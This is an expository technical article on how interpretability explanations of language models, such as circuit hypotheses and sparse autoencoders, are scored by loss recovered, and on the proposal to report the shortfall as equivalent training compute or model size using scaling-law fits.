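# Reporting what a circuit explanation misses as lost training compute or lost model size

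## How an explanation of a network is tested by its effect on the loss

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a neural network produce its outputs and what each part computes. Researchers propose explanations for parts of a language model and test how much of the model those explanations capture. A common test replaces one part of the model with the computation the explanation describes, then measures how much worse the model predicts text. Researchers usually report the damage as a percentage of loss recovered. Some have proposed reporting it instead as the training compute or the size of a model that predicts equally poorly. All three measures are calculated from the model's loss.

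### Next-token prediction and the loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss at one position, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. The average over many positions is the cross-entropy loss, and lower is better.

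Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 at one position, 0.1 at the next and 0.02 at a third. The losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91 nats, and their average is 2.30. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.1 at every position would have the same average loss. Guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats. Whatever the starting loss, an increase of 0.1 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) has fallen by about a tenth.

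Equal drops in loss do not correspond to equal gains in ability, because the loss averages over every kind of token. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. If a model learns arithmetic and its probability for those answers rises from 0.1 to 0.99, its average loss falls by only 0.0023 nats. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) remark in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the emergence of arithmetic would be "microscopic on the loss curve". The ability they studied, using earlier text to predict later text, helps with many tokens, and its arrival made a visible bump in the training loss.

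Abilities can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp jumps in ability when a model learns the attention patterns a task needs, with timing that varies randomly. But research reviewed in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that pretraining loss corresponds to capability across changes in size and architecture, as long as the training data stay the same. That evidence comes from models produced by training, so it may not apply to a model with one part replaced.

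### Circuit hypotheses and decompositions

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. Both read from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their results to it. The numbers these parts produce on a particular input are the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of this computation, meaning some of the parts and the connections between them. A circuit hypothesis is a claim about which parts produce a behaviour and what each part computes.

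The induction head is the standard example. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an attention head in an early layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "sat" carries the information that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the induction head, which is in a later layer, uses this information to attend to "sat" and raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. The rule does not depend on which tokens are involved, and Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens.

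Few parts of a large model can be described so simply. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, possibly because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. A decomposition is meant to avoid this problem by rewriting the activations or the weights as many simpler pieces, only a few of which are used on any one input.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that takes an activation vector x and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …, with most of the coefficients c equal to zero. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second, weighted by α, penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero.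 Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the second term and kept only the k largest coefficients. Their largest dictionary, for OpenAI's GPT-4, had 16 million directions.

A weight decomposition splits up the network's parameters. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices. Each of these pieces responds to one direction in the incoming activations and writes one direction out. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is at each position in the text. The decomposition is trained so that the model's output stays nearly the same when the unnecessary pieces are switched off, fully or partly, including in the combinations that a search finds most damaging. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the method left about 10,000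 pieces in use across 24 matrices, with about 205 pieces active at an average position.

Neither kind of decomposition is a complete explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network, describing what the components do, and checking the descriptions. An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately before anyone knows what any of its directions represents.

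### Substitution and ablation

Substitution applies the same test to a circuit hypothesis and to a decomposition:

1. Run the original model on a body of text and record its average loss.
2. Run it again on the same text, as far as the part under study.
3. Replace the output of that part with the output that the explanation predicts. For an SAE, this means passing the true activations through the autoencoder and putting the rebuilt version in their place.
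4. Let the rest of the network run normally on the replaced values.
5. Read the new average loss and subtract the old one.

Gao and colleagues did this at one point in GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through its layers. They replaced the whole residual stream there with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the later layers received nothing else. The loss is a more informative measure than the error in the activations, because an autoencoder can reconstruct most of a vector and still miss the features that matter most for the model's behaviour.

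Experiments on induction heads show how this test applies to a hypothesis stated in words. In a comment published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes experiments on two-layer transformers without MLPs. The researchers replaced the induction head's attention pattern with a hand-written rule that attended to the first token and to any token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. This recovered about 65% of the loss difference that removing the head would cause. Extending the rule to matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The extended rule therefore captured most of the head's effect on the loss but missed about a quarter of it.

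For a weight decomposition, the substitution changes the weight matrices, and the activations change as a result. Bushnaq and colleagues' original model had a loss of 2.71 nats. The substituted model's loss was 2.72 with every piece switched on, 2.84 with the pieces judged unnecessary turned down by random amounts, and 3.02 with only the pieces of high estimated importance left on. A single decomposition can therefore have several losses, depending on how strictly the experimenter suppresses the pieces judged unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for a faithful decomposition.

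Researchers often judge the size of such a gap by comparing it with the increase in loss from ablating the part, which means removing it altogether. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, which keeps its usual level but removes any information about the current text. Resample ablation replaces it with the part's output on some other input, so the values are realistic but come from the wrong text. The loss after ablation serves as a baseline. Percent recovered is the drop in loss from this baseline to the substituted model, as a percentage of the drop from the baseline to the original model.

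### How loss falls with training compute

A different yardstick comes from the training of language models. Across many training runs, the loss falls with the amount of compute in a regular way:

L(C) = E + K · C^(−γ)

C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. For a transformer, it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. E is the loss floor, the value the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. It is above zero because many sentences could continue in several ways, so even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability over the possible continuations. K sets how far above the floor the curve lies, and γ sets how fast the loss approaches the floor.

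The curve flattens because each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the second term, the distance to the floor, by the same factor, 10^(−γ). As the distance gets smaller, the same proportional cut removes fewer nats. The exponent γ is also small for language models, so a large multiple of compute reduces the loss only modestly, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

The curve describes compute-optimal training, which divides a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data to get the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and the number of training tokens should grow in equal proportion. The usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the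 same training compute because it was trained on four times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now often go far past 20 tokens per parameter on purpose, to get a small model that costs less to run. Such a model has used more training compute than the curve requires for its loss.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the Chinchilla data and fitted the loss again as a function of the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

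L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Under compute-optimal training the last two terms merge into a single power of compute. Its exponent is the product of the two exponents divided by their sum, a result that *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) derives. Here that gives γ ≈ 0.178 and K ≈ 2,700, and the curve takes these values:

| Training compute (operations) | Loss (nats) | Fall from the row above |
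|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.553 | |
| 10^21 | 2.305 | 0.248 |
| 10^22 | 2.141 | 0.164 |
| 10^23 | 2.032 | 0.109 |
| 10^24 | 1.960 | 0.072 |

These constants apply to one body of text and one tokenizer, and a model trained on other data needs its own curve. The floor, E, is also hard to estimate. It was 1.69 in the original Chinchilla fit and 1.82 in the refit, mainly because the optimiser in the original fit had stopped too early. The difference of 0.12 nats is nearly as large as the remaining distance to the floor in the last row of the table.

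The table also shows why a number of nats is hard to interpret on its own. The last 0.072 nats took ten times the compute, while a developer starting from 10^20 operations could get the same reduction with less than twice as much. When Bushnaq and colleagues turned down the unnecessary pieces of their model at random, the loss rose by 0.13 nats. That gap may look small or large depending on whether it is compared with the damage from ablation, the compute that training would need to close it, or the size of an ordinary model with the same loss. This leaves open which unit researchers should use to report how much worse a substituted model is than the original.

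## Percent of loss recovered and what it depends on

Percent recovered compares the increase in loss from substitution with the increase from ablation:

percent recovered = 1 − (L_sub − L_orig) / (L_base − L_orig)

L_orig, L_sub and L_base are the losses of the original model, the substituted model and the ablation baseline on the same text. A substitute that leaves the loss unchanged scores 100%, and one that raises the loss as much as ablation does scores 0%. The score depends heavily on the form of ablation, which the experimenter chooses.

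### Causal scrubbing

A circuit hypothesis implies that some activations do not matter for the behaviour it explains. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests this by applying resample ablation to those activations. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should barely change.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to two induction heads in a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. The researchers counted only predictions made after certain tokens, chosen because copying from earlier text then helps more than knowing which token usually comes next. The original loss on these predictions was 0.160, and running the induction heads on a different text raised it to 0.213. The score is the share of this 0.053 gap that a hypothesis closes.

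An attention head forms a query at the current position, compares it with a key at each earlier position, and copies a value from the positions that match. The first hypothesis, the standard account of induction, was that the query and the value depend only on the token at their own position, while the key depends only on the token before, which a "previous-token head" in the first layer supplies. The researchers tested these claims separately and recovered 90% of the loss for the value, 79% for the key and 51% for the query. Testing all three together recovered 35%.

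Later hypotheses allowed the induction heads to use more of the first layer. Including the other first-layer heads, with their attention fixed at its average pattern, raised the loss recovered to 62%. Letting the queries and keys draw on the last three tokens raised it to 76%. Running four of the first-layer heads without replacement gave 91%, but this hypothesis included few claims about what those heads do. A more specific version, which treated three of the heads as attending only to the current token when forming the queries, recovered 86%. Adding a rule for some of the previous-token head's exceptions raised this to 89%.

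A less specific hypothesis can therefore score higher. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that replaced nothing would recover 100% of the loss without explaining anything. The scores also depend on which tokens the experiment counts, and they fall when it counts every token.

### Use with sparse autoencoders

SAE researchers kept the ratio but changed the baseline to zero ablation, which Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used to define the score in 2023. A year later, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues used the same definition in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* to compare gated SAEs with conventional SAEs on models of up to seven billion parameters.

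Recent papers still use this measure. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports recovered loss for SAEs on two openly available language models, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. It writes the score as (L_sub − L_base) / (L_orig − L_base), which is the same quantity rearranged. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) also uses the zero-ablation score, to test SAEs whose dictionaries take much less storage.

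A percentage can make a large difference look small, as in one of Mendoza-Smith's results. In layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B, a standard SAE recovered 98.3% of the loss. An SAE with 293 times fewer learned dictionary values recovered 82.8%, which Mendoza-Smith describes as retaining 84% of the standard SAE's recovered loss. But the compressed SAE leaves 17.2% unrecovered, compared with 1.7% for the standard one, so it raises the model's loss about ten times as much.

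Scores can also fall below 0% or above 100%. In layer 5 of Pythia-70M, Mendoza-Smith's standard SAE scored below zero, meaning that inserting it raised the loss more than setting the activations to zero did. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found scores above 100% for some SAEs on an attention layer of Gemma-7B. The text they used differed somewhat from Gemma's training data, and replacing that layer's output with its mean lowered the loss.

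### How the baseline sets the score

Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, and inserting an SAE raises it to 3, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token by almost two thirds. If zeroing the residual stream halfway through the model gives a baseline loss of 13 nats, the SAE recovers 1 − 1/11, or about 91%, of the loss. The same SAE recovers 80% with a baseline of 7 nats and 50% with a baseline of 4 nats. To recover at least 90%, an SAE may add up to 1.1 nats with the 13-nat baseline but only 0.2 nats with the 4-nat baseline.

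Measured baselines vary by much more than this. Rajamanoharan and colleagues zeroed different parts of Gemma-7B, whose original loss on their text was 2.54 nats. The loss rose by these amounts:

| Layer | MLP output zeroed | Attention output zeroed | Residual stream zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 13.6 |
| 13 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 27.8 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 17.0 |
| 27 | 23.6 | 0.54 | 9.9 |

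Removing one MLP or attention layer usually does little harm, because the residual stream still carries the outputs of all the others. Zeroing the residual stream, however, removes everything the model has computed so far. In layer 27, the last layer, this gives a loss of 12.45 nats, the same as a uniform guess over Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. In layer 13 it gives 30.4 nats, far worse than a uniform guess, because the remaining layers receive an input unlike any in training and assign high probabilities to wrong tokens.

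Two of the conventional SAEs in the study show the effect on the score. One replaced the residual stream in layer 6 and the other in layer 13. They damaged the model equally, each giving a substituted loss of 3.18 nats, but the first scored 95.3% and the second 97.7%. With a uniform guess as the baseline, both would have scored about 93.5%.

An SAE can recover a higher percentage of the loss than an SAE on another part of the model and still add more loss. In layer 13, a residual-stream SAE recovered 97.6% and added 0.66 nats, while an SAE on the MLP output recovered 51% and added 0.02 nats. One percentage point corresponds to 0.28 nats in that layer's residual stream and about 0.0005 nats at its MLP output.

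The induction-head experiment used a baseline with a loss only slightly above the original model's, so high scores were hard to reach. The standard account of induction scored 35% and left the loss about 0.034 above the original. It would have scored 99.7% if the baseline had been a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens.

A high baseline loss can also give a good score to a model that predicts worse than chance. Redwood's researchers applied causal scrubbing to a small model that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, using the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs as their baseline. The model was very confident, so shuffling made it confidently wrong and gave a baseline of about 4 nats. One hypothesis scored 72% with a loss of 1.22 nats. Since 26% of the sequences were balanced, always assigning that probability to "balanced" would have given a loss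 of 0.57 nats.

### How much of the loss a weaker model recovers

The formula also works when the substitute is a different, weaker model. Leo Gao, lead author on the GPT-4 autoencoder study, has guessed that GPT-2 would recover about 90% of GPT-4's loss against a zero-ablation baseline. GPT-2 has a tiny fraction of GPT-4's capabilities, so if he is right, a substitute can score 90% and still lack most of what GPT-4 can do.

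Published losses for GPT-3 allow a close test of this guess. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, measured GPT-2 and GPT-3 on a large collection of web pages, books, code and academic text. They reported the loss in bits per byte of text, which allows comparisons between models with different tokenizers. A uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary would cost 4.58 bits per byte on this collection. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, give figures for two much simpler predictors on the same collection. A unigram model knows only how common each token is, and a bigram model knows only which tokens tend to follow the current one. Taking the uniform guess as the baseline and the largest GPT-3 model as the original gives these scores:

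| Predictor | Loss (bits per byte) | Share of GPT-3's loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 4.58 | 0% |
| Unigram frequencies | 2.89 | 44% |
| Bigram frequencies | 2.04 | 66% |
| GPT-2 small | 1.23 | 87% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.05 | 91% |
| GPT-3 (largest) | 0.72 | 100% |

A table of which tokens follow which would therefore recover about two thirds of GPT-3's loss. This figure is slightly too high, because the bigram loss was measured on the same text that supplied the frequencies. GPT-2 XL recovers 91%, although GPT-3 has over a hundred times as many parameters and GPT-3's loss is 0.78 nats per token lower. GPT-4's loss on this text is not public. If it were 0.6 bits per byte, a figure chosen only for illustration, GPT-2 XL would still recover 89%, so Gao's guess looks about right.

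GPT-2 and GPT-3 had different training data, which accounts for some of the gap between them. For example, GPT-2 is especially weak on computer code. The Pythia models avoid this problem because they were all trained on the same data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports their losses on a single text as 4.54 nats for the 70-million-parameter model, 3.95 for 160 million, 3.19 for 1.4 billion and 2.97 for 6.9 billion. The smallest model recovers 80% of the largest model's improvement over a uniform guess, with about a hundredth of its parameters. The 160-million model recovers 88% and the 1.4-billion model 97%.

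The early part of the gap is easy to close because simple text statistics account for much of it. Belrose and colleagues also found that Pythia models learn these statistics very early. They generated artificial text from unigram and bigram frequencies and tested the models on it throughout training. The loss on this text reached a first low point between steps 64 and 256, then rose as the models began to rely on more complex patterns. If the baseline is near a uniform guess, an explanation therefore gets most of its score for preserving abilities a model learns at the very start of training.

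### Comparing methods at one site

Most SAE papers use percent recovered to compare methods, and the choice of baseline matters much less for this purpose. If two SAEs replace the same activations in the same model, L_orig and L_base are the same for both. The score then falls linearly as the substituted loss rises, so the SAE with the lower loss always scores higher. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that switching to mean ablation or to the raw loss increase would change only the numbers on the vertical axis of their graphs. Their conclusion that the new SAEs outperform conventional ones at equal sparsity would still hold.

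The score is also easy to compute because it takes only three loss measurements on one model. A comparison with the compute or size of other models requires their losses too.

A ranking still does not show how large the differences are. In layer 13 of Gemma-7B's residual stream, two SAEs had close scores of 97.6% and 98.7%, but the first added 0.66 nats to the loss and the second 0.36.

A good rank also doesn't show that an SAE has found meaningful directions, and neither does any other score based on loss, whatever its unit. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs in which either the encoder or the decoder keeps its random starting weights throughout training. Substituting these SAEs into a model gave only modestly worse loss than substituting fully trained ones. A version whose decoder could move slightly from its random start matched and sometimes beat the fully trained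 SAEs.

### Mean ablation and the raw loss increase

Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider mean ablation a better-justified baseline than zero ablation. An SAE with no directions in use outputs a constant, which training pushes towards the average activation. This constant carries no information about the text, but it does less damage than a vector of zeros, so the SAE gets a positive score when zero ablation is the baseline. One of their SAEs, on the MLP output of layer 6 in Gemma-7B, used an average of 0.2 directions per token, with none in use on most tokens, and still scored 42%. With mean ablation as the baseline, the score falls towards zero as the SAE uses fewer directions.

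In mean ablation, the mean depends on which text the experimenter uses to calculate it, and it may be unlike any activation the model produces. Resample ablation uses realistic values, but these can give later layers false information about the text. The two methods can also give different estimates of how much a part matters. Suppose a model has a backup that takes over when a part stops responding to the text. Mean ablation triggers the backup, so the loss barely rises and the baseline is low. Resampling may not trigger it, in which case the baseline is higher. Under any of these methods, the baseline also varies between parts of the model.

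Reporting the raw loss increase, L_sub − L_orig, removes the baseline. Rajamanoharan and colleagues switched to it in their next paper because it can be compared directly across different parts of one model. Delisle and Tan also report it, calling it "splice cost". They found a similar problem in another common SAE score, the percentage of variance explained, which measures how closely the SAE reproduces the activations. In some models, a few extremely large activations put almost all the variance along a single direction, which an SAE can reproduce easily. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. When they handled the dominant direction separately, the raw loss increase fell by up to 44% in the affected models.

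The raw increase in loss is a poor measure of how well an SAE captures the part it replaces. Zeroing the attention output in layer 13 of Gemma-7B adds only 0.014 nats, so an SAE there that always output zeros would raise the loss by less than the MLP SAE that recovered 51%. The percentage of loss recovered for the all-zero SAE would correctly be zero.

Comparisons between models are harder still, even in bits per byte, because the same drop in loss takes more compute when the loss is already low. Going from 70 million to 160 million parameters lowered Pythia's loss by 0.59 nats, while going from 1.4 billion to 6.9 billion lowered it by only 0.22. An SAE that adds 0.22 nats to the 6.9-billion-parameter model therefore cancels the benefit of a fivefold increase in size, but the same increase in loss in the 160-million-parameter model undoes less than half the benefit of roughly doubling the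 size from 70 million. Comparing SAEs across models requires converting nats into something like training compute or model size.

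## Equivalent training compute: the proposal and the calculation

Equivalent compute is the fraction of the original training compute that ordinary training would need to reach the substituted model's loss. Suppose a model took 10^24 operations to train, and with an SAE inserted it predicts text only as well as a normal model trained with 2 × 10^23 operations. Its equivalent compute is 20% and its compute shortfall is 80%. The calculation requires the losses before and after the substitution and a scaling curve, but no ablation baseline.

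### Origin of the proposal

An early version appears in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a dialogue posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 December. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research objected to scoring explanations by the loss they recover relative to mean ablation, because GPT-2 small would already score highly as a substitute for GPT-4. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind asked about measuring the share of the loss difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 that an explanation recovers. Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the percentage, and that researchers would still have to decide how high a score is good enough.

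Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, suggested taking the absolute loss and finding where it falls on a scaling curve for training compute. He had in mind an explanation of a whole language model, not of one layer. He thought an explanation most needs to cover the gap between GPT-2 small and GPT-4. He estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's loss, with unigram or bigram frequencies as the baseline, would bring the model down to the level of GPT-3.5. He called this a rough figure that he still had to check.

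Leo Gao made a similar suggestion the following spring. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), a forum post published on 25 April 2024, announced the work on gated SAEs. In a comment below it, Gao questioned the zero-ablation baseline and proposed "the equivalent compute efficiency hit" as a more natural measure. Arthur Conmy, one of the post's authors, understood the term to mean how much less compute it would take to train a second language model to the same loss as the original with the SAE inserted.

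In June 2024, Gao and colleagues used this measure in their study of GPT-4. The model's loss with their largest autoencoder inserted corresponded to training with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They preferred the measure to loss recovered because of the same doubts about zero ablation.

Lucius Bushnaq, later the lead author of the weight-decomposition study, then argued for the same conversion more generally. He pointed out that most SAE papers report the loss on a linear scale, which hides how much more a given rise matters when the loss is low. He also suggested a version that counts parameters instead of compute, the idea behind equivalent size.

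### From two losses to a fraction of compute

The scaling curve gives the loss for a given amount of compute, L(C) = E + K · C^(−γ). Equivalent compute requires the reverse, the compute for a given loss. Subtracting the floor E and solving for C gives

C = (K / (L − E))^(1/γ)

Applying this to the substituted model and to the original, then dividing one by the other, removes K:

equivalent compute = ((L_orig − E) / (L_sub − E))^(1/γ)

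The fraction in brackets is the ratio of the two models' distances from the floor. Raising it to the power 1/γ magnifies the difference, because γ is small. If a substitution doubles the distance to the floor, the equivalent compute is 11% for γ = 0.317 and only 2% for γ = 0.178, the value in the refitted Chinchilla curve.

For a small rise in loss, d = L_sub − L_orig, the formula simplifies. The equivalent compute is (1 + d / (L_orig − E))^(−1/γ), and when d is much smaller than the distance to the floor,

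compute shortfall ≈ d / (γ · (L_orig − E))

The denominator is the slope of the scaling curve at the original model. It measures how many nats the loss falls for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, which means multiplying compute by about 2.7. The shortfall therefore measures the damage relative to the improvement that further training was giving. Extra compute barely improves a model whose loss is close to its floor, so even a small rise in loss cancels a large share of its training.

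### A worked example

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, use this conversion to measure how much repeated documents in the training data harm a model. They first fitted a curve for training without deliberate repetition, using six models of 34 million to 344 million parameters, built like Alibaba's Qwen3 models and trained on 20 tokens of educational web text per parameter. The curve has a floor of E = 2.365 nats and an exponent of γ = 0.317.

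The 344-million-parameter model took about 1.4 × 10^19 operations to train, and its loss on the curve is 2.93 nats, or 0.56 above the floor. Suppose inserting a decomposition raised this loss by 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9 nats. These increases are hypothetical because the study tested no decompositions, and the fit to six small models only illustrates the method. The last column below uses a uniform guess as the baseline, whose loss is about 11.9 nats with a vocabulary as large as Qwen3's.

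| Rise in loss (nats) | Equivalent compute | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 90% |

With a substitute that recovers 90% of the loss, this model predicts as well as one trained with a twentieth of the compute. With 99% recovered, a loss increase of 0.1 nats, it still only matches a model trained with 40% less compute. The approximation for small increases gives 56% instead of 40%, so it is already inaccurate at 0.1 nats. At 0.01 nats it gives 5.6%, close to the exact 5.4%.

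The same rise of 0.1 nats changes the equivalent training compute by very different amounts at different points on this curve. The last row extends the curve to a hundred times the compute used by the largest of the six models.

| Model | Distance to the floor (nats) | Equivalent compute after a rise of 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 34 million parameters | 2.45 | 88% |
| 93 million parameters | 1.29 | 79% |
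| 344 million parameters | 0.56 | 60% |
| 100 times the compute of the 344-million model | 0.13 | 17% |

The damage from repeated data follows this pattern. Chudnovsky and colleagues kept the repeated share at 10% of the training tokens and varied how often each repeated document appeared. At the most damaging frequency, the smallest model lost 19% of its compute and the largest lost 33%. On the fitted curve, these losses of compute correspond to a rise in loss of about 0.17 nats for the smallest model and 0.08 nats for the largest. The largest model lost more compute even though its loss rose less than half as much.

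### Reading the fraction off the model's own training curve

A researcher can estimate equivalent compute with less work if the original model's developer recorded the loss during training. The researcher finds the point in that run at which the loss matched the substituted model's. If a model trained on 300 billion tokens had that loss after 60 billion, the equivalent compute is 20% of the original. This method needs no other models, and the architecture, tokenizer and training data are automatically the same. But it measures something slightly different, because a scaling curve gives the best loss for each amount of compute, with a different model size at each point, while a training curve follows a single model size.

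*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) uses the Chinchilla law to simulate training curves for 20 model sizes, then traces the scaling curve, which is the lowest loss that any of them reached at each amount of compute. Each training curve touches the scaling curve where the model's size is the best choice for the compute used so far, and lies above it everywhere else. Before that point the model is too large for the data it has seen, and a smaller model would have reached the same loss with less compute, while after it the model is too small, and a larger one would have made better use of the remaining compute.

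The two curves have the same slope where they touch, so for a model that stopped training at its compute-optimal point, they give nearly the same equivalent compute for small rises in loss. For larger rises, the training curve gives a higher equivalent compute, because earlier in training the model was larger than optimal for the compute used up to that point.

Training far past the compute-optimal point has the opposite effect. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the loss of a one-billion-parameter model cannot fall below 2.17 nats, however much data it is trained on. After a trillion tokens, the loss is 2.26 nats and the training curve is almost flat. A rise of 0.1 nats more than doubles the distance from that limit and returns the loss to a value it had early in training. The table compares this model with one of the same size trained on 20 billion tokens, close to the compute-optimal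 amount.

| Training tokens | Rise in loss (nats) | From the scaling curve | From the training curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.1 | 48% | 51% |
| 20 billion | 0.3 | 14% | 19% |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 32% | 12% |
| 1 trillion | 0.3 | 5% | 2% |

These figures assume that the loss at each point in the run is as low as it would be if training had been planned to end there. Actual training curves are higher because developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, over the course of a run. The loss falls as the updates become smaller and less noisy. Halfway through, the learning rate is still high, so the model has a worse loss than one whose schedule was planned to finish at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues made this criticism of earlier scaling studies in their Chinchilla paper.

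Reading the loss partway through a run, before the learning rate has finished decaying, makes a decomposition look better than it is. The original run reaches the substituted model's loss later than a shorter, completed run would, so its training curve overstates the equivalent compute. Suppose the high learning rate adds 0.05 nats to the loss in the middle of the 20-billion-token run. A substitution that raises the loss by 0.1 nats would then have an equivalent compute of 70% instead of 51%. If checkpoints are available, a researcher can correct for this by resuming training from several of them, lowering the learning rate, and measuring the loss at the end of each short run.

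Pearce and Song also trained models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters under several learning-rate schemes, and found that the scheme hardly changed the estimate of how model size should grow with compute. That result doesn't remove the problem here, because a schedule can raise the loss of every checkpoint without changing the best model size.

Overtraining also complicates the scaling-curve method, because an overtrained model has used more compute than the curve gives for its loss. The billion-parameter model used 6 × 10^21 operations for its trillion tokens, but compute-optimal training could have reached the same loss with 29% of that. Chudnovsky and colleagues divide by the compute actually used, which suits a study of wasted training. Doing the same for a decomposition would give the untouched model a score of 29%, and 9% after its loss rose by 0.1 nats. The formula with two losses avoids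 this by taking both amounts of compute from the curve, so a substitution that changes nothing scores 100%.

### Uncertainty in the floor and the exponent

In the comments on the post about gated SAEs, Nanda agreed that a compute measure would be useful but said that getting the scaling laws precise enough is "a pain". Chudnovsky and colleagues calculate that, with their exponent, a 1% change in a model's distance to the floor changes its equivalent compute by about 3%, so the fit has to be precise. They fitted three constants to only six models, which they consider barely enough, and treat their compute figures as point estimates. But their figure of 33% for the largest model held up when they left out each model in turn.

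On their curve, the smallest model is 2.45 nats above the floor and the largest is 0.56 nats above it, so an error in the floor affects the larger model more. This contradicts their statement that smaller models are closer to the floor and therefore more uncertain.

The effect of such an error depends on whether the exponent is adjusted to match. To test this, one can take the loss that the published curve gives for each of the six models, assume a different floor, and fit K and γ again. For the 344-million-parameter model, this gives:

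| Assumed floor (nats) | Refitted γ | Rise of 0.1 | Rise of 0.3 | Rise of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0.276 | 63% | 29% | 5% |
| 2.365 | 0.317 | 60% | 26% | 5% |
| 2.50 | 0.363 | 56% | 23% | 4% |

The answers change by only a few percentage points, although the assumed distance to the floor ranges from 0.43 to 0.73 nats. A higher floor is closer to the model's loss, which raises the shortfall, but it also leads to a larger fitted exponent, which lowers the shortfall. If γ stayed at 0.317 while the floor changed, the equivalent compute after a rise of 0.3 nats would range from 19% to 34%. Combining a floor from one fit with an exponent from another is therefore a mistake.

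The refits agree because all three curves pass close to the same six losses. The smallest of the six models used about 1% of the largest one's compute, so every fraction in the table lies within the models' range. A researcher with a family of models like this could interpolate between the measured losses instead of using the formula, without estimating a floor. If the rise in loss is small, one extra model trained with somewhat less compute would be enough to estimate the slope.

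The floor matters more for large models, where researchers often have to extrapolate. The original and refitted Chinchilla curves, whose constants Pearce and Song list, give different results for these models. For a compute-optimal model trained with 10^24 operations, a loss increase of 0.1 nats is equivalent to keeping 8% of the training compute under the original curve and 5% under the refitted one, a relative difference of more than half.

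Leaving out the floor makes a much larger difference. An earlier scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had no floor and an exponent of 0.057. Under that law, the same rise from a loss of 1.96 nats would be equivalent to keeping 42% of the training compute. Pearce and Song attribute the low exponent partly to the missing floor and recommend always including one.

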